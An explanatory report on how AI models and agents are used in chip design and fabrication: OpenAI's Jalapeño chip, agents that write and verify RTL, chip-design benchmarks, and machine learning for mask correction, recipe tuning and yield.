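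OpenAI began using GPT-4o on Jalapeño's design in early 2025. The models worked on two parts of the chip: the vector unit, which applies one operation to a whole list of numbers, and the matrix unit, which does the large multiplications that make up most of a language model's work. 凤凰网 reports these results:

| Circuit | Reduction in standard-cell area | Other change |
|---|---|---|
| A multiplier | About 15% | Takes one clock cycle instead of two |
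| An adder | About 15% | Still takes two cycles |
| The whole vector unit | About 13% | |
| The whole matrix unit | About 10% | |

The multiplier is the most impressive of these, because a faster circuit usually needs more area. It may have needed less because a one-cycle circuit doesn't have to store intermediate results between cycles, as a two-cycle circuit does.

These changes went into the manufactured chip, and OpenAI says tests on the silicon confirmed them. The percentages are still OpenAI's own estimates, and it gave a different one in August. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI put the reduction at 8% for the vector unit and 10% for the matrix unit. OpenAI also told SemiAnalysis that the new blocks had better timing and power than the initial ones, but didn't say under what conditions it had measured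 this. Both vector figures may be right, because the 13% covers only standard cells. If these take up about 60% of the unit, the whole unit shrinks by about 8%.

### OpenAI's work with AMD

Jalapeño was OpenAI's first chip, so its early circuits may have left more room for improvement than those of an experienced company. OpenAI's work with AMD is a harder test. OpenAI's models rewrote the SystemVerilog code of important blocks in AMD's flagship GPU, which AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. 凤凰网 reports that power, performance and area (PPA) improved by up to 14%. On blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU, the gains were below 10%.

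OpenAI says this took less than five months and the same progress would normally take about a year. If so, the work went at least 2.4 times as fast as usual. That is striking for a mature product, but the year is an estimate, since AMD did not have a second team improve the same blocks without AI. The 14% is also the best result, not the average, and a single PPA figure does not separate gains in power, speed and area.

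AMD has used some of the changes in chip designs it recently sent for manufacture and added others to its production design files for later versions. OpenAI has not reported any measurements on finished AMD chips, so the gains so far are only predictions from design software. Such predictions are usually accurate enough for companies to rely on when they send a design for manufacture. However, a 14% improvement in one block does not make the whole GPU 14% better.

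OpenAI also has a financial interest in AMD. Under their partnership, OpenAI receives AMD shares in stages as it deploys AMD's chips, and it says that receiving them also depends on AMD's share price reaching certain targets. OpenAI is now working with Synopsys to train a model called GPT-Synopsys to use design software as a professional engineer would, so it may soon have a product to sell to other chipmakers. But AMD would have little reason to put the changes into its own products if they did not help.

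### What a 10% saving means for a whole chip

Suppose the matrix unit takes up 30% of a chip, and AI makes the unit 10% smaller. That frees 3% of the chip's area, which the designer can use in two ways.

One is to make the chip smaller. A wafer that held 70 chips would then hold about 72, and the yield would rise slightly.

The other is to keep the chip the same size and fill the space with more arithmetic circuits. Ten now fit where nine did before, so the matrix unit can do 11% more calculations per second. A language model speeds up by less than that. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) explains that reading a prompt depends mainly on computing speed, while writing the answer depends more on how fast the memory supplies data. If a chip spends half its time on each, only the time spent reading prompts gets shorter, and the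 chip completes about 5% more work. The extra circuits also use power.

OpenAI seems to have chosen the second way, since it says the better circuits let it fit more computing performance into the chip. Jalapeño's main die (the piece of silicon that does the computing) is already about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so OpenAI could not simply have made it bigger. The package also contains six stacks of memory, according to Tom's Hardware, and smaller arithmetic circuits do not make those cheaper or faster.

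SK hynix's result with DSO.ai shows the same effect in a real product, where a 15% reduction in cell area made the chip only 5% smaller.

Circuit improvements of this size can explain only a small part of Jalapeño's performance. OpenAI reports that the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three public language models. SemiAnalysis watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory. Shan and colleagues call the comparison somewhat unfair, because Jalapeño has a newer type of memory and will compete with Rubin rather than Blackwell. They credit much of its efficiency to an architecture that moves less data. A revised version of the chip, already in the factory in August, should do about 25% more work per watt than the first.

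AI may have contributed more through software. OpenAI used its models to write programs for Jalapeño. For selected parts of one language model, these programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions written by human experts. The speedup for the whole model is smaller, but such improvements don't require a new tape-out, and similar work can speed up chips already in data centres.

### How long Jalapeño took

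OpenAI's figure of nine months covers only part of the project. Shan and colleagues report that work began in mid-2024 and that the chip taped out in November 2025, about 16 months after OpenAI started hiring the team.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team, and design work begins |
| Early 2025 | The team starts using GPT-4o on the design |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
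| June 2026 | OpenAI announces the chip, with samples running in its laboratory |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes the first test results |
| End of 2026 | OpenAI plans to start using the chip in data centres |
| 2027 | Production increases gradually, with most of the year's output near the end |

Both figures can be right. OpenAI presumably dates the start of the initial design to February 2025, nine months before tape-out. The earlier months probably went into hiring, planning and choosing an architecture. A summary line in the June announcement says the chip went from "design to production" in nine months, but the text below it makes clear that OpenAI means tape-out. Large-scale production will come more than a year after tape-out.

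How fast the project looks depends heavily on the starting point. A custom chip usually takes 18 to 24 months, so finishing in nine would save 9 to 15 months. That fits what *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) claims, that OpenAI cut typical development times in half. Finishing in 16 months would save only two to eight months.

Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, an analysis by a technology consultancy, counts the usual time from the first concept, which makes 16 months the closer comparison. But an established chipmaker does not have to hire a whole team first, so the fair figure for Jalapeño is probably between 9 and 16 months, which is fast even at the upper end.

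### How much of the speed came from AI

In June, OpenAI attributed the speed partly to its models and partly to Broadcom's experience and close work between hardware and software teams. In August it went further, saying that AI had enabled the team to reach tape-out in nine months. According to All About Circuits, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that the amount of time the models saved "was very surprising to us".

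Brockman said on OpenAI's own podcast that engineers gave the models components that people had already optimised, and the models used large amounts of computing power to find further improvements. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations that would've taken humans* quotes him as saying that this led to "massive area reductions". He added that human designers could have found all of these optimisations. Experts had often already thought of them, he said, but they were so far down the list that reaching them would have taken another month. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) says this work cut weeks from the schedule.

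So the models found ordinary improvements that the engineers had no time for. This is still valuable, because design teams always reach their fixed tape-out date with ideas left to try, and AI lets them try more of those ideas before then.

At a Synopsys event, Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, described a wider use of AI. According to Futurum, his engineers start hundreds of agents that work overnight on verification, timing and area. The agents read the logs, look for the cause of a problem, and adjust the settings and the order in which the tools run. This overlaps with what DSO.ai and Cerebrus do, but a language model can also read an error message and fix its cause. Ho said the work is much less straightforward than having an agent write and test ordinary software.

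AI agents that run overnight could save more than a few weeks, especially in verification, which takes about half of project time. Suppose a chip would normally take 18 months, including nine months of verification. If AI made verification twice as fast, the project would take 13.5 months. Even eliminating verification entirely would only shorten the project to nine months. In practice, the savings would be smaller because verification overlaps with other work.

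OpenAI also had advantages that had nothing to do with AI:

- **Broadcom:** Futurum notes that Broadcom had spent about a decade developing packaging for custom AI chips, including Google's TPUs, and that it also supplied the networking technology.
- **An experienced team:** Ho had helped build several generations of TPU and co-founded a company that made verification tools, according to Optica's *Richard Ho*.
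- **Money and a fresh start:** Shan and colleagues point to OpenAI's heavy spending and pragmatic design decisions. The chip also did not have to run software written for an older one.

Shan and colleagues nevertheless see the schedule as proof that AI accelerates chip design. It probably did here, but we can't tell by how much from one chip without a comparison. Brockman's account suggests that improving the circuits saved weeks, and Ho's suggests that agents saved more time elsewhere. It seems plausible that AI saved one to four months in total. That would be a substantial part of the project's overall time saving if the project is counted as 16 months, but a minority of it if the project is counted as nine.

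A chip started today might gain more from AI. The Jalapeño team began with GPT-4o and finished in November 2025, and OpenAI's newer models are much better at optimising small open-source processors. OpenAI said in August that its second-generation chip was deep in development. The team and the partnership with Broadcom already exist, so if the new chip takes much less time than Jalapeño did, better AI will be a more likely explanation.

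## Language-model agents that write and check chip designs

The tools described so far improve a circuit or layout that already exists. Since late 2025, companies have also built agents that produce the design itself. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running tools and reacting to their output.

Earlier attempts were simpler or needed a person at every step. Kundu's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* traces the idea back to DAVE, a 2020 version of GPT-2 that generated small logic circuits. Researchers led by Hammond Pearce later designed a chip called QTcore-C1 in conversation with GPT-4 and had it manufactured, according to NYU Tandon, the engineering school where they worked.

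### How an agent gets from a specification to a layout

An agent follows much the same steps as a human team:

1. **Plan.** The agent reads the specification and writes a design document, which lists the circuit's modules and what each must do in every clock cycle.
2. **Write RTL.** It writes the code for each module.
3. **Generate tests.** It writes a testbench for each module.
4. **Simulate.** It runs the tests on a simulated copy of the circuit, first for single modules and then for the whole design.
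5. **Debug.** If a test fails, it searches the waveforms, which record every signal over time, for the first wrong value. It works back to the cause, edits the RTL and simulates again.
6. **Synthesise and lay out.** It runs the synthesis, placement and routing software.
7. **Fix timing.** It reads the software's report on the slowest paths, changes the RTL or the tool settings, and repeats the tests in case the change broke something.

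Steps 4 to 7 may repeat many times. Language models can do this work despite frequent mistakes because the simulator and the timing report expose many of the errors, and the agent can try again.

### A processor from a 219-word specification

Design Conductor, the agent built by the start-up Verkor, went through all these steps in about 12 hours. Krishna and colleagues gave it a 219-word specification for VerCore, a processor that had to run the RISC-V instruction set, which anyone may use for free. They also supplied the RISC-V manuals and Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor.

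The specification called for a five-stage pipeline, in which the processor executes one instruction while decoding the next and fetching the one after that. The targets were a clock rate of 1.6 GHz, an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, and the highest possible score on CoreMark, a standard test of small processors.

The agent wrote and reviewed a design document before writing any RTL. In reviewing the multiplier, it traced seven situations cycle by cycle, such as an addition that needs the result of a multiplication still in progress. It found two major concerns and three minor ones. The agent then wrote the modules and tested each one separately.

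Next, the agent ran whole programs on the simulated processor and compared the results with Spike's. The waveform file for one short test contained 403 signals. The agent converted the file to a table and wrote a Python script to find the first value that differed from Spike's. This is how it found the bug described earlier, in which the processor failed to discard an instruction after a jump.

Once the programs ran correctly, the agent worked on speed. At 1.6 GHz, each signal has 625 picoseconds to arrive. One decision was how many cycles the processor should lose when it jumps to another part of a program. Losing one cycle instead of two speeds up programs. If a fifth of instructions cause a jump, it saves an average of 0.2 cycles per instruction. But it also requires more logic in a single cycle, which may force a slower clock. The agent took versions of both kinds to layout and found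 that losing one cycle worked better. It also designed a fast four-stage multiplier, which the specification had not mentioned.

The finished layout runs at 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the target, and scores 3,261 on CoreMark. Krishna and colleagues compare this to an Intel Celeron SU2300, a low-end processor that they date to mid-2011. Without its caches, VerCore covers 2,809 square micrometres, so an 800 mm² AI chip could fit about 285,000 copies.

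Nobody had manufactured VerCore when Tom's Hardware reported on it. Its clock rate is an estimate from design software and an academic model of a 7 nm process. Five-stage processors are a common university exercise, and many RISC-V designs are online, so the language models' training data probably included similar designs.

Krishna and colleagues describe several errors:

- The agent sometimes treated Verilog as ordinary software, which runs one line after another, although the parts of a circuit all work at once. It once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster.
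- When a version missed its timing target, it began a major redesign of the pipeline before looking for a simpler cause.
- Its first designs for passing results between instructions were often too slow, and it noticed only when it saw the timing report.
- Without the limit on cycles per instruction, it sometimes produced a much slower processor.

The last of these matters most for real projects. A specification has to state every requirement in a form the agent can measure, and working out those requirements takes experienced architects. Krishna and colleagues nevertheless predict that teams with such agents will tape out the most complex chips in 3 to 6 months instead of 18 to 36. They offer little evidence for larger designs. They report that the agent fixed functional and timing problems in a 13-stage processor, but they give no measurements.

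### Larger and less familiar designs

The second version of Design Conductor uses models released in April 2026 and needs less guidance. Krishna and colleagues asked it to design VerTQ, an accelerator for a Google method called TurboQuant. TurboQuant compresses the data about preceding text that a language model keeps in memory as it writes. VerTQ makes these data 4.3 times smaller and does part of the model's calculations without decompressing them.

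The agent received a request of about a page, the TurboQuant papers and an existing software version. Over 80 hours it chose an architecture, wrote and tested the modules, connected the simulated accelerator to software that runs language models, and produced a layout for an FPGA. The design has 5,129 arithmetic units and meets its 125 MHz target. Krishna and colleagues know of no earlier hardware for TurboQuant, so the agent is very unlikely to have copied a finished design. This makes VerTQ better evidence of design ability than VerCore, though the agent could still get the correct outputs from the software version.

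They also describe three smaller designs. The times and costs below come from their comparison with VerCore:

| Design | Time (hours) | Token cost (VerCore = 1) | How the agent tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore processor | 12 | 1 | Whole programs, compared with Spike |
| 32-bit adder and subtractor | 9 | 2.1 | 918,000 calculations, compared with a Python library |
| New function for a network switch | 4 | 0.8 | 23,000 data packets |
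| Encryption circuit | 48 | 4 | Official test cases and about 100,000 random ones |
| VerTQ accelerator | 80 | 12 | One small language model with a very short text |

A circuit's size is a poor predictor of how much work it takes. The adder is tiny, but it cost twice as much as the whole processor because the agent tested it heavily. The switch function cost little, probably because the engineers had specified almost every detail in advance.

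VerTQ's testing was much lighter than a commercial chip would need. The agent ran all 36 layers of the language model, but with a context of only 64 tokens, because it did not have enough simulation servers. Krishna and colleagues suggest that an emulator or more servers would allow tests with a context of 32,000 tokens.

The newer agent has other weaknesses. It sometimes proposed complicated RTL changes when a different tool setting would have solved the problem, and it aimed for clock rates that were too high. When asked a simple question about a design, it could spend 20 minutes rechecking the code before giving an answer it already had. Krishna and colleagues now consider human review the main bottleneck.

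In November 2026, OpenAI published two experiments of its own with RISC-V processors, along with the results for Jalapeño and AMD. Its models optimised existing processors in one and designed a processor from a specification in the other. OpenAI reports that the existing designs improved, and presents the work as a sign of progress with GPT-6 Astra. Optimising is easier to check because the new processor's behaviour can be compared with the original's, whereas an agent that starts from a specification has to get the behaviour right first.

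A start-up makes the bolder claim that AI agents designed a new kind of processor, Frostbite, with 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core (Downing, 2026, *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*). The claimed advantage was 3.83 times on the 15 workloads without AI tuning. In-order cores, a simple type that executes instructions strictly in sequence, are already fairly power-efficient, so this would be a remarkable result if it held up. But the tests took place before manufacture, and comparing Frostbite with one simple core does not show how it would perform against the best commercial processors.

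### What the benchmarks measure

Agents do much worse on some tests that other people set. In October 2026, Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents released a chip-design benchmark on which the best agent scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. That agent ran on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, so a weak language model does not explain the score. ChipAgents, which sells design automation, deliberately made the test harder, and this leaves more room to show later improvements.

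A second benchmark concentrates on physical design, the steps from a netlist to a finished layout. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PDAGENT-BENCH*, tested 11 models on 353 problems:

| Type of task | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic knowledge | 90 | Explain a concept in timing or routing |
| Reading reports and analysing timing | 22 | Find the problem in a congestion report |
| Root-cause analysis | 21 | Explain why a layout misses its targets |
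| Writing scripts | 210 | Write the commands for one step in commercial software |
| Complete layouts | 10 | Take a circuit from RTL to a finished layout |

Many of the practical problems come from chips the researchers designed themselves. Three experts reviewed every question and reference answer. Another language model graded the written answers against a list of key points, so an incomplete explanation could earn partial credit.

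GPT-5.5 scored 73.3% on root-cause analysis, but Li and colleagues found the models much weaker at operating the tools and at tasks with many stages that depend on one another. The ten complete layouts range from an elevator controller with 176 standard cells to an Nvidia accelerator with almost 1.5 million. On the larger layouts, the effects of a poor early decision may appear only hours later, after routing.

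Instructions written by human experts improved the results considerably. With such instructions, models that can interpret images placed macros better than leading conventional and reinforcement-learning methods did. The instructions evidently supplied some working knowledge that the models lacked.

### Letting a compiler write the RTL

Engineers can also give an agent better tools, such as high-level synthesis (HLS). In HLS, a designer describes a calculation in C++, and a compiler turns it into RTL. The compiler schedules the operations in each clock cycle, which an agent writing RTL directly has to work out for itself.

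In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, Ding, Zou and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) compared agents designing circuits in RTL and in C++. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6-sol each design circuits for an FPGA both ways. Their 11 tasks included parts of language models and of robot vision, and they used nine for the direct comparison. Each agent had up to five one-hour rounds and saw its results after every round.

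The agents could see only one test input. A design counted as valid if it passed a hidden set of tests, fitted on the chip and left at least 40% of each of the chip's resources free. Both models produced a valid C++ design for all nine tasks. GPT also produced a valid RTL design for all nine, but Gemini failed on three.

Where both approaches worked, the C++ designs were 2.31 times as fast on average. Ding and colleagues then let the agents edit the RTL that the compiler had generated. The average after editing leaves out two cases. On the other 13, the advantage rose from 2.16 to 2.62 times, so editing the RTL made the designs about 21% faster.

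A task from robot vision shows where the advantage comes from. A camera system often draws several overlapping boxes around the same object, and the circuit has to keep the best box and remove the others, from a list of up to 8,192. When Gemini wrote the design in C++, it added two short instructions that told the compiler to process 256 boxes at once, and the compiler produced almost 44,000 lines of Verilog. When Gemini wrote RTL directly, it produced 378 lines, for a circuit that searched 32 boxes at a time and removed overlaps from only eight at a time.

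The C++ version was 12 times as fast but used about 22 times as many of the FPGA's basic logic units. That was sensible because the agents were aiming for speed within a fixed amount of space, but on a manufactured chip the extra area would cost money. GPT's own RTL for the same task was 1.8 times as fast as its C++ version, so direct control can produce a faster design when the agent is good enough to use it.

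Some of the later edits were small. In another task, the compiler multiplied a number by both a minimum and a maximum, then kept the larger product. The sign of the number determines which product will be larger, so Gemini's version uses the sign to choose first and then multiplies once. This cut the number of multiplier blocks from 64 to 32.

The compiler, which contains decades of human design knowledge, helped the weaker model most and made up for most of the difference between the models. On the six tasks where every combination worked, Gemini's designs were 40% as fast as GPT's in RTL and 95% as fast in C++. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the individual results are less reliable than the overall pattern.

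### Why demonstrations look better than benchmark scores

Part of the gap comes from selection, because a company can try many tasks and publish the best results. Krishna and colleagues present four designs from the second version of their agent and say they tested it on many more, but they do not give a success rate. Benchmark scores include failures, and benchmark makers usually leave out tasks that every model can already do.

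The agents in these demonstrations also get unusually good feedback. The simulator Spike computes the correct result for any RISC-V program, and standard software libraries do so for encryption and arithmetic. An agent can keep revising its design until its results match this reference. Engineers designing a new product often have to write the reference themselves while the requirements are still changing.

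Small error rates compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it completes 35 steps without an error only 17% of the time. If it catches and repairs four out of five mistakes, the error rate per step falls to 1% and it succeeds 70% of the time. An agent can therefore do much better on a long task with a reliable check after each step than on an equally long one without such checks.

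An agent that scores 16.6% may be useful on far more than a sixth of a chip designer's everyday tasks, because engineers can choose the suitable ones and correct the results. The low score doesn't measure the share of the job an agent can do, but it does suggest that agents cannot yet take over a commercial project without close supervision.

### Verification and the problem of wrong tests

Verification takes about half of project time, so agents could save more time on it than on writing RTL. They can already draft test plans, write testbenches, run the tests, group failures by likely cause and search waveforms for the source of each failure. In the second version of Design Conductor, verification and timing were the most expensive parts, as they are for human teams.

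One bug in VerTQ was in a fast circuit that the agent had built to approximate exponentials with a polynomial. Comparison with a software model showed that the error was too large for some inputs, so the agent switched to a more accurate polynomial. Most other differences from the software model came from harmless rounding, but the agent still had to investigate each one because any of them could have been a real fault.

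More tests alone do not make a design safe. The 918,000 tests of the 32-bit adder cover only about one in 20 trillion of its possible inputs. The agent chose many of them to cover awkward cases, which helps a great deal, but only with the cases it identified.

A more serious problem arises when the same agent writes the design and the tests. Suppose a specification says that an 8-bit adder must stop at 255, the largest number it can represent. The agent overlooks this requirement and builds an adder that starts again from 0, so for 200 + 100 the circuit outputs 44 instead of 255. If the agent makes the same mistake in its tests, it will give 44 as the correct answer, and the faulty design will pass no matter how many of them it runs.

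Measuring coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, does not solve this either. The faulty adder can reach 100% coverage because coverage measures which parts of the code ran, not whether the tests' expected answers were right.

Formal verification replaces individual tests with a mathematical proof. An engineer or agent writes a property, such as "if the true sum is above 255, the output is 255", and a program tries to prove that it holds for every possible input. For the faulty adder, the program would find a counterexample such as 200 + 100. The equivalence checkers that OpenAI used on Jalapeño are one type of formal verification tool.

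But a proof shows only that a circuit satisfies the stated property under the stated assumptions, and an agent can get either wrong. An agent that misread the specification could write "if the true sum is above 255, the output is the sum minus 256" and prove that the faulty adder satisfies it. It could also write the right property but assume that the sum never exceeds 255, so the proof would skip every case in which the adder fails. Formal verification also becomes difficult for large circuits, because each additional stored bit can double the number of states. A circuit with only 100 stored bits can have 2^100 states, or about 10^30.

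The best protection is a source of correct answers that does not share the designer's mistakes. That source was Spike for VerCore and the hidden tests for the UCLA experiments. The UCLA researchers extended their tests until they exercised every branch of the C++ reference. A company can also have a second team or agent write the tests without seeing the RTL, or insert bugs on purpose to see whether the tests catch them. Two copies of the same language model may still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, so an engineer should check the important properties.

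This limits how far agents can shorten verification. They can write and run many of the tests, but people still have to decide what the chip should do and whether the tests check for it. Krishna and colleagues expect human teams to move more verification to the start of a project, so the agent has a reliable test to work towards. That would help with errors in the RTL, but much less with requirements that change halfway through.

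### Commercial tools

The large EDA companies now sell their own agents. Cadence offers ChipStack, which writes designs and testbenches, runs tests and debugs failures. Synopsys has Autopilot and is training GPT-Synopsys with OpenAI. These companies have an advantage over start-ups because they control the tools an agent has to run and already work with most chip designers.

Cadence advertises productivity gains of up to ten times for ChipStack, but this claim is much weaker evidence than a measured result. "Up to" describes the best case, and such gains usually apply to one task, such as writing a testbench. The figure may also leave out the time engineers spend checking the output. As with DSO.ai and Cerebrus, a proper test would need a control team without the agent, and it would also need a count of the bugs each team missed. A clock rate from design software is more informative than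 a productivity claim, and a measurement on a finished chip is better still.

The start-ups ChipAgents and Verkor build agents for other companies' design teams. Ricursive, founded by the creators of AlphaChip, wants AI to design better AI chips, which would then train better AI. The speed of that loop would depend on manufacturing as well as design.

### The shortage of design data

Language models learned to program partly from the enormous amount of published software. Chip companies publish very little of their RTL, because a competitor could learn from it or copy it. The public designs are mostly small processors, student projects and research circuits. Krishna and colleagues think this imbalance explains why their agent sometimes treated Verilog as ordinary software.

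Engineers also learn from the rest of a project's record, including failed layouts, timing reports, bug histories and the reasons for each change, as well as from the finished RTL. Companies keep almost all of this private. Factories also protect detailed data about their processes, which is one reason researchers use academic process models such as the 7 nm one behind VerCore.

Even a company that sells agents to many chip designers cannot easily pool what it learns from them. Verkor runs a separate copy of Design Conductor for each customer and lets no code or memories pass between copies. Customers would be unlikely to accept anything else, but the agent cannot use one customer's mistakes to help another. A large chipmaker can train a chip-design model on its own archive, as Nvidia did with ChipNeMo. This favours companies that already have decades of designs.

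Agents can partly make up for missing data by practising. A model can write a circuit, run the simulator and design software, and learn from the results, much as models practise on programming problems with automatic tests. This should work best for tasks with a quick and reliable check, such as making an adder smaller without changing what it does. It is harder for architecture, where a mistake may become clear only after months of further work, and for large layouts, where a single trial can take days. Practice also requires computing power and design-software licences, while a company with its own archive can start from its engineers' past results.

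## Machine learning in the chip factory

Once a design reaches the fab, machine learning can help raise the yield and bring a new process into full production sooner. Fabs collect a lot of data on both but publish very little of it, so most of the evidence on finished chips comes from company statements.

### How defects determine yield

The simplest yield formula is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the defect density, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre. A × D is the average number of defects per chip. If defects land at random, the formula gives the share of chips that have none.

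A large AI chip measures about 8 cm², and about 64 of them fit on a standard 300 mm wafer. At 0.2 defects per cm², the average chip has 1.6 defects, and only 20% of the chips work, or 13 per wafer. Halving the defect density more than doubles the output, to 29 working chips per wafer, or 45%. For a 1 cm² phone chip, the same improvement raises the share that work only from 82% to 90%.

Real defects tend to cluster, for example along a scratch, so several land on the same chip and more of the other chips have none. A common correction is Y = (1 + A × D/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means stronger clustering.

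Chipmakers can also sell chips that are partly broken. An AI chip consists largely of identical computing blocks, and the designer can include more than the product needs. Nvidia's H100 has 144 such blocks, and Nvidia sells its main version with 132 of them switched on. Suppose the blocks cover 80% of a chip and a defect in the other 20% always ruins it. A wafer then gives these numbers of saleable chips:

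| Assumption | D = 0.2 | D = 0.1 | Gain from halving D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only perfect chips count | 13 | 29 | 2.2 times |
| Only perfect chips count, defects cluster (α = 2) | 20 | 33 | 1.7 times |
| One defect in the blocks is acceptable | 29 | 47 | 1.6 times |
| Any number of defects in the blocks is acceptable | 46 | 55 | 1.2 times |

A cleaner process is therefore worth much less to a designer who has included plenty of spare blocks. It still helps, because chips with fewer bad blocks can go into faster, more expensive products.

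### New and mature processes

The formula assumes that defects are random, like specks of dust that can land anywhere, but systematic defects recur in the same place or pattern. A certain shape may always print too thin, or a machine may etch too deeply near the edge of every wafer. If such a fault ruins a fifth of the chips, a yield of 45% falls to 36%.

Systematic defects cause much of the yield loss in a new process. Engineers have to find each one and fix it by changing a mask, a machine setting or the design. In a mature process, they have already fixed most of these defects, and their main job is to keep thousands of steps stable as machines wear out and get dirty.

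Small faults add up over so many steps. Micron, the US memory maker, says its process has about 1,500 steps. If each step ruined 0.05% of the chips, only 47% would survive all of them.

Machine learning works better on a mature process than on a new one because a mature process produces far more data. *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* (2026) puts the complete records for one lot of wafers, typically 25, at 300 to 800 gigabytes on modern processes. A new process has produced few wafers, and each change to a recipe makes some of the old data less relevant. Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and Engineering Expertise in the Fab* explains that an algorithm trained on so little data tends to memorise it instead of finding a general rule.

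Fabs use machine learning for these jobs, among others:

| Use | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Mask correction | The chip's layout and a model of how it will print | Adjusted shapes for the mask |
| Recipe tuning | Results of earlier trials | Machine settings to try next |
| Virtual metrology | Sensor readings from a machine | A predicted measurement, such as film thickness |
| Run-to-run control | Measurements or predictions for recent wafers | Small changes to the settings for the next wafers |
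| Defect inspection | Microscope images and maps of failed chips | The type and position of each defect |
| Yield analysis | Test results and the history of each wafer | A list of machines or steps that may be at fault |

### Correcting the masks

The most advanced DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, which is much longer than the finest features they print. The light spreads as it passes through the mask, so corners come out rounded and lines end too early. Optical proximity correction (OPC) changes the shapes on the mask to compensate:

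1. The software splits the edges of each shape into short pieces.
2. It simulates how the mask will print.
3. It measures the edge placement error, the distance between each printed edge and its intended position.
4. It moves the pieces to reduce the error, then simulates the mask again.

If a line prints 6 nm too short, the software extends it on the mask. This also changes how much light reaches the neighbouring lines, so the software has to check and correct those too.

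Inverse lithography starts from the pattern engineers want on the wafer and calculates which mask would produce it. The software can change any part of the mask, so the result often has curved shapes that look little like the original layout. These masks can print more reliably, but calculating them takes much more computing.

Even ordinary correction of a typical set of masks can take 30 million hours of processor time, according to ICT Business. That is about a month on 40,000 processors running day and night.

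Nvidia's cuLitho software library runs these calculations on GPUs. In 2024, Nvidia reported that 350 systems with its H100 chips could do the work of 40,000 CPU systems. In joint tests with TSMC, cuLitho made the work 45 times as fast for curved masks and nearly 60 times as fast for conventional ones. Nvidia later advertised a speedup of up to 25 times with its newer Blackwell chips. 이 (2026) reports in *엔비디아·지멘스, 차세대 AI 칩 노광 연산 최대 12배 가속* that Nvidia and Siemens have combined cuLitho with Siemens' Calibre software for a speedup of up to 12 times.

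The benefit to TSMC looks much smaller. In June 2026, Nvidia (2026) put it at a 20 to 50% improvement in cost effectiveness or cycle time, at the same cost of ownership. Both kinds of figure can be right, because each H100 system replaced about 114 ordinary ones but costs many times as much. The 2026 figure takes cost into account, so it is the better guide to what a fab gains. If TSMC shortened a month of calculation by 20 to 50%, the masks would be ready 6 to 16 days sooner. It could instead use the extra speed to make more accurate corrections, which would raise the yield.

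Most of this speedup comes from faster hardware rather than AI, since cuLitho mainly does physics calculations. Nvidia reports that adding machine learning makes the process twice as fast again. A generative model produces a nearly finished mask, and conventional simulation completes it. The simulation should catch most of the model's mistakes, but it can't detect errors in its own assumptions. If it is wrong about how the light-sensitive coating behaves, every chip made with that mask may have the same fault.

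Language models can also help edit the recipes that correction software needs. A recipe is a file of instructions that can include tens of thousands of lines of rules for particular patterns. Engineers add a rule whenever they find a spot that prints badly, and a new rule can interfere with the old ones. In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) had an agent edit such recipes. It could read the manuals, examine the layout and run commercial correction software ten times for each of 20 small test layouts. After each trial, it recorded what had worked and under which conditions.

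The agent reduced the average worst error from 18.3 to 5.4 nm on the layer that forms the transistor gates, and from 22.1 to 15.7 nm on the first wiring layer. These are large gains for so few trials. Bayesian optimisation, the search method described earlier, reached only 17.9 and 21.8 nm. It could adjust only the settings the researchers had chosen in advance, while the agent could write a new rule for a new problem. But all the results come from simulations of layouts based on an academic 45 nm process, so they don't show how the agent would do on a leading-edge mask.

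### Tuning process recipes

Manufacturing machines have recipes too. A recipe for etching holes in a wafer with plasma, an electrically charged gas, sets the gas flows, pressure, power and temperature. There may be trillions of possible combinations, but one experiment costs more than $1,000, so engineers usually test only about a hundred.

The best-known controlled study of this work, *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), is now more than three years old. It compared engineers with algorithms at Lam Research, a US company that makes etching machines. In a game on a simulator, players developed recipes for etching a deep, narrow hole by choosing 11 settings. Six measurements of the result, such as the hole's depth and its width at the top, had to be within set limits. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of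 success. Each recipe cost $1,000, and each batch of recipes another $1,000.

Six engineers took part. Three were senior, each with over seven years in the field, and the other three were juniors in their first year. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000.

The researchers then ran three versions of Bayesian optimisation 100 times each. The algorithms started with 32 random recipes and no other information about etching. In a second test, they started with the best engineer's results up to a certain point and searched narrower ranges of settings.

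| Approach | Result |
|---|---|
| Best engineer alone | $105,000 |
| Algorithms alone | 13 of 300 runs cost less than the engineer |
| Engineer hands over at the earliest point tested | 20 to 43% of runs cost less, depending on the algorithm |
| Engineer hands over at the best point | Median cost of $52,000 with the best algorithm |

The researchers let one of the unaided runs continue past the engineer's $105,000, and it took $739,000 to reach the target.

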